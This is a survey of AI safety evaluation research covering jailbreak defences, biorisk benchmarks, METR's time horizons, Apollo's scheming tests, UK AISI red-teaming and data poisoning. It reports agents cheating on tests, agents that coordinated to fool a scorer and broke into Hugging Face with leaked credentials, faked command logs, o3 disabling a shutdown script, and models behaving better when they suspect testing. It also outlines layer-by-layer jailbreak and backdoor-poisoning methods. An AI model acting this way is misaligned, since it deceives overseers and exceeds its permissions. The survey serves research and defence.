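| Jailbreaks written by another model (TAP) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
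| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

On Llama 3, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores on ordinary capability tests dropped by less than 1%, but the model wrongly refused 6.2% of a set of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm that the training texts didn't resemble. The researchers limited their claims to conversations with a single request.

The first serious challenge came within weeks, when Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to an attack that the original team had already tried and raised its success rate to 100%. This attack feeds numbers straight into the model in place of words, so it only works for someone who has the model's parameters. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to attacks in ordinary text, but thought it showed that the developers had overestimated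 their defence. Nasr and colleagues proved him right in 2025, when their adaptive attacks also reached 100% against circuit breakers.

Zou and colleagues had also tried a simpler approach that doesn't change the model. A small classifier monitors the model's representations and stops the answer if they look harmful. On Llama 3, the better of two classifiers cut the average attack success rate across five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the classifier. Given what happened to circuit breakers, the result is weak evidence that the classifier would work against attackers who did.

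### Tests of dangerous knowledge

CAIS helped build two tests of what a model knows, which matters if its safeguards fail. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from March 2024, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions chosen to indicate whether a model has hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

WMDP is also meant to test unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. If the knowledge is really gone, no jailbreak can extract it. The team's unlearning method, a forerunner of circuit breakers, pushes the model's representations of hazardous material towards a random direction, so that the model does badly on WMDP but keeps its general language ability.

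Multiple-choice tests are a limited measure of risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests. It also notes that a benchmark built for unlearning isn't designed to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which CAIS published with the biosecurity group SecureBio in April 2025, measures practical knowledge of how to diagnose and fix problems in virology experiments. People normally learn this by working in a laboratory. Many of the questions include images. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and test-takers must select every true statement and no false ones to get it right. Even four statements allow 16 possible selections, so guessing works at most about 6% of the time.

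*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists when given the same questions.

Scores have risen since, though more slowly than on many other tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that OpenAI's model scored about 54% without OpenAI's Codex agent software. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection's own Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. These figures aren't directly comparable with o3's because the questions differ.

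The strong performance of open models is a concern because users can remove their safeguards, and many don't have strong safeguards to begin with. On a separate SecureBio test with 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or less.

It is much less clear how much a model with a high VCT score helps someone with no training. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, using only an AI model. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Both models score more than twice as high as experts on the VCT questions, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. The trial was tiny, involved no laboratory work and was run by a company with a model to release. It does suggest that novices can struggle to ask the right questions, even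 when a model answers experts' questions well. The one high score is also a reason not to rely on averages, since a single capable person could be enough to cause harm.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

CAIS researchers have also questioned whether tests like these measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many "safety" benchmarks mostly track general capability. A company can then build a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

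To check this, they combined each model's results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 70% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked 26 chat models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed, using a correlation from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

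| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| HarmBench, with three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting the attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
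| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They included some earlier work by Hendrycks, who was the lead author of ETHICS and of a set of naturally confusing photographs. Models' scores on the photographs had a 97.9% correlation with their accuracy on ordinary images.

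HarmBench did much better, since a developer can't raise a model's score on it just by making the model more capable. If anything, more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. The earlier finding about size came from comparing models within the same family, whereas Ren and colleagues compared models from many developers, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Ren and colleagues reverse WMDP's scores so that ignorance counts as safety, and conclude that the benchmark isn't prone to safetywashing because scaling up a model makes its score worse. But a strong negative correlation with capability also means that the score mostly reflects capability. A small, weak model gets an excellent safety score because it knows very little about anything. WMDP is more useful for comparing one model before and after unlearning than for ranking different models.

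Defenders of the other benchmarks can make a similar argument. If researchers keep the model fixed and change only the safety method, a higher score can't come from a larger model. Ren and colleagues reply that people ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite a bias benchmark that included one set of questions only to check ordinary comprehension, yet Google DeepMind reported the score on those questions as a safety result.

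Some safety problems may in fact shrink as models improve. A model that has learned fewer falsehoods is safer in at least one way. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, but they think that if a problem will shrink without safety researchers, those researchers should work on something else. They also point out that more capable models have greater potential for misuse, so better truthfulness scores don't mean lower risk overall.

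This is a good argument about where to spend effort. But the evidence doesn't support the further claim that theoretical work on alignment is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. The correlations show that popular alignment benchmarks are poor measures of what the theorists worry about, which many theorists would accept, but not that the worries are mistaken.

CAIS has responded by designing tests that separate the two. MASK, from March 2025, measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied when pressured to.

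### Recent work

Much of what CAIS has published in 2026 is less closely related to red-teaming. It includes studies of political bias and of "functional wellbeing", which the researchers define as models behaving consistently as if some things were good or bad for them. They don't claim that today's models are conscious, but they report that jailbreaking lowers this measure. If this kind of wellbeing turns out to matter morally, red-teaming would do harm that nobody currently takes into account.

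CheatBench, released in September 2026, is closer to the alignment tests that red teams run. It gives agents difficult tasks in ten categories, along with opportunities to cheat, such as finding hidden answers, copying another agent's submission or interfering with the grading. Researchers then examine what the agents did. The results are relevant to other evaluators because an agent that cheats can spoil a test of something else. When Reflection AI ran a SecureBio test of DNA design, Beam searched its test environment for files that looked like graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, so its score remained valid.

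## What have other non-profit evaluators found?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests how much work AI agents can do on their own. In June 2026, its score for an OpenAI model depended heavily on how its staff treated the runs in which the model cheated, which is the behaviour CheatBench counts. Cheating is now a common problem for outside evaluators, as is models' growing tendency to recognise when they are being tested.

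### METR's time horizon

METR measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long an agent can run without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

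METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, with the same instructions as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and several people review any run that looks like cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

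p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. If β were 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The 50% is an average over tasks that vary widely. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

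The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally.

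The interval is so wide because METR can only estimate the horizon if the agent fails often enough. The original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that most took eight hours or less. Once an agent completes nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is at or beyond the length of the longest tasks, and a few results on those tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR also had to guess the human time most often for the longest tasks. It enlarged the suite in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*), but by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

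Cheating made the next measurement even harder. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model, a version with fewer safeguards, and the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on whether METR counts such runs as failures, counts them as successes or excludes them.

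METR responded by building harder tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week on the longer tasks, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse on the update's tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

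The main criticism of METR's time horizon is that it overstates how much real work AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter pieces of real research work than METR's chart suggests, and that the difference is growing. METR has long accepted part of this. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. It found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result. METR also measures how long tasks take humans by timing people new to the task, who take longer than an employee who knows the code. The horizon is useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but a one-week horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week.

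### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

METR also investigates what agents do when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, the Berkeley-led test of turning software flaws into working attacks, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI invited METR to assess the incident independently, and both published their reports on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

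Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement limited them to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13, and excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

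METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to broken tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent has to use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is unintentionally impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents shared a store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board.

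According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, the agents worked out within four hours how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They would have passed if they had submitted the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up. A few agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the experiment.

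The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. Early on July 12, most of them stopped when many runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not establish.

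METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding the scorer, and less by stealing answers. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for what the agents did. METR had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, but 89 also did so for solutions or other agents' records. When the labelling model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60 and solutions or records for roughly 30. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

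It is clearer from the transcripts that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Many noted this and continued. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a real researcher for access because it amounted to social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

METR had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack (about 5% of the agents were copies of it). METR caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, because the agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes that METR found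 were small, obvious tests.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings. A commenter on the report's post on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US investigators have after a plane crash. METR also thinks a thorough investigation needs more access than it had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include running the models involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour and searching the training data for similar incidents.

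The problem isn't confined to OpenAI, since the UK AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests.

### Apollo Research and models that recognise tests

The agents in ExploitGym changed their behaviour because they wrongly believed a check was in place. Apollo Research studies whether models also behave better when they think someone is testing them.

Apollo is no longer a non-profit. It began as one, under the legal umbrella of another organisation, and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) says the change makes it easier to meet growing demand for its work. It has taken money from investors and is developing software to monitor AI coding agents. To protect its mission, it has reserved two board seats for directors independent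 of the company and its funders, although the second seat will exist only when the board grows.

Apollo specialises in testing AI models for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Its tests give a model a reason to hide something, such as a broken rule or a deliberately poor performance, and then check what it does. In a 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the rate of deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%.

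This result is much harder to interpret because the models often wrote in their chains of thought that the situation might be a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), says that the training against deception at least doubled how often this happened. He also compared early and late versions of a separate experimental model from a single training run meant to improve its capabilities. The share of cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The later version regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

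The researchers checked whether recognising a test changed how a model behaved. When they removed passages recognising the test from a model's reasoning and let it continue, deceptive behaviour increased. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them, it decreased. Similarly, when Anthropic suppressed internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

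This weakens any behavioural test, because the test may measure only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at a rate m in the others. The tester then observes misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − s) × m. If the observed rate is 0.4% and the model recognises 20% of tests, the rate in unrecognised situations is only 0.5%. If it recognises 99% of them, the rate is 40%. The tester can't tell from the score which case applies, and the chain of thought gives only a minimum for s, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

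The example is deliberately extreme. In the actual experiments, awareness explained only part of the change in behaviour. A model might also behave well during real work because it mistakes the work for a test, but a developer can't count on that, particularly as models get better at telling the difference.

An obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this takes a lot of work and can backfire when the model's information about the world is wrong. In one of Apollo's tests, an o4-mini model did not accept that a successor called o5 existed, and the team had to rewrite the scenario. Training a model to be less aware of being tested is also risky, because it may only learn to stop mentioning that awareness. In the joint study, awareness rose again even after researchers removed examples with signs of it from the training data.

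Researchers have found signs that models can recognise when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised alignment tests and often understood their purpose. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. More recently, the blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Apollo now argues that outside testers need to work inside the companies, partly because tests of a finished model come too late.

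### FAR.AI's attacks on layered safeguards

Evaluation awareness is less of an obstacle to testing whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, because a successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail whether or not the model detects the test. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, specialises in this kind of attack.

Companies increasingly combine refusal training with filters, so that an attack has to get past several layers. In *STACK* (2025), Ian McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI and other organisations built such a system from openly available models. Existing attacks succeeded 0% of the time on a set of catastrophic requests. The team then designed an attack that targeted the layers one at a time and combined the results, and it succeeded 71% of the time. A version developed on a similar system, without access to the target, succeeded 33% of the time.

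Layers therefore multiply an attacker's difficulty only if the attacker has to beat them all at once. If the system reveals which layer blocked a request, the attacker can work on that layer alone, so one easy improvement is to make every refusal look the same. This result came from FAR.AI's own system, so it doesn't show that companies' products are equally weak. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5's safeguards for OpenAI, it found partial weaknesses but no jailbreak that beat every layer and still produced high-quality answers, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model.

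FAR.AI also tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Matthew Kowal and colleagues had one model argue with another playing a user, on topics from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and violence. A third model judged whether the first had tried to persuade. Many leading models did, even on plainly harmful topics, and jailbreaks made them more likely to try. A follow-up in 2026 found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. These tests measure attempts, so they don't show that anyone would have changed their mind.

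### RAND and stolen models

Someone who steals a model's weights, or numerical parameters, can remove its safeguards, just as users of open models can. RAND, the research institute behind the Cold War simulations described earlier, has done the best-known work on preventing such theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the data centre's network. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop: (1) amateurs; (2) professional criminals who take easy opportunities; (3) organised crime groups and malicious insiders; (4) leading state hackers in their ordinary operations; and (5) the most capable states in the operations they care about most.

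The report first recommends simple measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. No company could reach the fifth level at the time, and the report predicted that doing so would require help from national security agencies. The levels gave companies and governments a common way to describe security, but the study is an expert analysis and did not test any company's defences, so a company that says it meets a level still needs someone to check by trying to break in.

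### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

The danger of a stolen or jailbroken model depends on what a person could do with it. Evaluators worry most about biology. SecureBio, which helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, checks what models know about the subject, sometimes before their release. Such tests don't measure how much a novice would gain from using a model.

RAND tried a more direct test in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Christopher Mouton and colleagues had small teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use a chatbot. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. However, the study didn't test whether anyone could carry out the plans in a laboratory, and it used chatbots from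 2023.

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, ran the first large randomised trial in an actual laboratory. The results appeared in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues. The team randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together represent the main steps of producing a virus from genetic material.

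Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm.

The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped somewhat, but the trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices working on their own.

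The trial is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are several generations newer, or about people with some training. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments put too much weight on hands-on knowledge that people supposedly can't get from text. The trial is evidence against the strongest version of their argument, since most participants failed even with detailed advice available. Repeating the trial with newer models would be more useful than arguing further about these numbers.

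### Palisade, Transluce and Redwood

Palisade Research builds demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, largely to inform policymakers and the public. In its best-known experiment, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Critics replied that the set-up was artificial and that the model might have just been trying to finish its task. The experiment shows that an instruction didn't guarantee obedience, but it is weak evidence of anything like a wish to survive.

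Transluce builds open tools for understanding models. One of them, Docent, uses AI to search large collections of agent transcripts for unexpected behaviour, such as cheating, and for signs of a broken test environment. Outside evaluators need tools like this because they can't read everything their agents write, but the model that reads the transcripts can be unreliable, as METR found at OpenAI.

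Redwood Research, which contributed a researcher to the Hugging Face investigation, works mainly on what it calls AI control. Its researchers assume that a model might be working against its developer and test whether monitoring and restrictions would still prevent serious harm. A red team plays the hostile model, or instructs a real model to cause damage without getting caught, while another team tries to stop it. This approach is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness because the result doesn't depend on the model behaving honestly when it thinks nobody is watching. However, the red team must be at least as good at sabotage as the model would be, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve.

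## What has the UK AI Security Institute learned by attacking safeguards?

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every AI system whose safeguards it had tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. One took an expert ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. These findings come from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests. Before publishing the report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

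### A testing body without legal powers

The UK government set up the institute in November 2023. In February 2025, it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name, added a team on criminal misuse and stressed risks with security implications. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) notes that the change followed controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the institute's director at the time, described the new remit as clearer and more focused. The institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and the Trends Report has a chapter on it.

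The institute belonged to the science ministry until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the ministry. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It still can't block the release of a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it can't compel a company to share one either. They argue that its early access to new models, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat.

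The institute can still advise ministers. In November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027.

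The AI Security Institute set out its research agenda in May 2025. *Updates on AISI's work*, its dated list of publications, lists separate strands of work on chemistry and biology, AI's influence on people, model transparency, and AI control, which Redwood Research also studies. The institute's Red Team attacks safeguards and also tests whether models misbehave when nobody is attacking them.

### How the institute tests safeguards

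The result of a safeguard test depends first on what access the developer gives testers. Through the ordinary public interface, they face the model's refusal training and all its filters, as a criminal would. Some interfaces leave out certain filters or let customers train the model further, and the institute warns that such interfaces can add weaknesses that are hard to fix. With an open-weight model, testers can change whatever they like.

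The testers also need harmful requests that break the developer's policies and the model has learned to refuse. The institute keeps its high-risk tasks secret, unlike HarmBench's requests, so that developers can't train on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are realistic or equally difficult.

An expert then poses as an attacker. The expert can try public jailbreaks first and, if those fail, develop a new one. The aim is a universal jailbreak, so getting one forbidden answer isn't enough.

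The institute counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with most of the requests and answers them nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. The second condition matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, found this effect in many techniques that got models to comply.

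The main result is how long the expert needed to break the safeguards. The expert has no fixed time limit, although a test before release has to finish early enough for the developer to act on it. An attack success rate would be much less informative, because if skilled people eventually break every system, every system gets the same score, while the time they need can still differ widely. The security industry rates safes similarly, by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools.

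The institute measures how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak because an attacker can reuse one. If finding the jailbreak takes seven hours and it works on 200 requests, the attacker spends about two minutes per request.

The time experts need to beat safeguards can also help a developer decide whether those safeguards are good enough. In May 2025 the institute published an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the example, a developer measures how much effort its red team needs to beat the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. The estimate is much less certain than the measurement because it requires assumptions about how many people would try and how soon they would give up.

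### What the 40-fold increase means

The institute's best-known result compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. Breaking the second system's safeguards took an expert over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required inventing a new universal jailbreak.

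It is good evidence that a developer can make an expert's job much harder. In the same period, OpenAI had trained models to reason about its safety rules before answering, Anthropic had added filters that check conversations as they happen, and companies had put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

The 40-fold figure is weaker evidence of a general trend because it comes from only two models. The institute doesn't name them, so they may have come from different developers. It also found that two models released at around the same time can require very different amounts of expert time for the same kind of request. Some of the 40-fold difference could therefore be a difference between developers, and it would be a mistake to expect another 40-fold increase six months later.

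The two times also measure different kinds of work, because in the first test someone had already done the hard part and published it. If someone published the jailbreak from the second test, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness. So the time an attack takes depends partly on what attackers have already shared.

A 40-fold increase in effort doesn't mean the risk fell 40-fold. The extra hours would stop an attacker who gives up after an hour, but not one who has a free week. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

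### Uneven protection

The average quality of safeguards matters little to an attacker who can choose the weakest system. In its latest tests for the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute could break some systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The Institute attributes the difference mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which of their systems they choose to protect best.

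Protection also varies within a model. Jailbreaks for biological misuse often took much longer to find than jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse. One reason is that companies may build a monitoring model for one subject only. Another is that requests are easier to block when few people have a legitimate reason to make them. Even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

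More capable models weren't reliably safer. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Center for AI Safety researchers also found a weak relationship between capability and HarmBench scores. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

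Open-weight models had the least protection, since users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. According to outside data cited in the Trends Report, open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A closed model's safeguards may therefore keep a dangerous ability from most people for only months before open models catch up. The institute argues that this delay is still worthwhile because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

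### What automation does to expert time

In February 2026 the institute published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes it harder to judge safeguards by how much expert time a jailbreak takes. If a team spends 300 hours building a program that can then break each new system overnight, the first jailbreak takes 300 hours of expert work and the next takes almost none, even if the second system has better safeguards.

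An attacker using a program like this is limited by the cost of computing, the number of attempts and the chance of getting caught. An automated search usually needs many attempts, so even a developer who misses individual requests may notice the pattern and close the account. Test results would be more useful if they included these quantities as well as the expert's hours.

Expert time is still useful for comparing two systems if the experts have the same tools and public knowledge, but it is less useful for comparing tests from different years. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study of how evaluators' choice of attacks can also make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

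### Poisoned training data

A jailbreak is an attack on a finished model. An attacker could also act earlier by publishing documents that a developer will later collect from the web and train on. This is called data poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase but act normally otherwise.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need far more documents to poison larger models. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would mean far more documents for larger models because they train on more text. The team included researchers from the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

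The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. To make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The researchers checked this by measuring how much the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text rose after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase was over 200 by the end of training.

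The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the training text, calculated from the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
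| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

A likely explanation is that a larger model sees more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also learns more from each example, and these two effects roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets give attackers more places to put the same number of documents.

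They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

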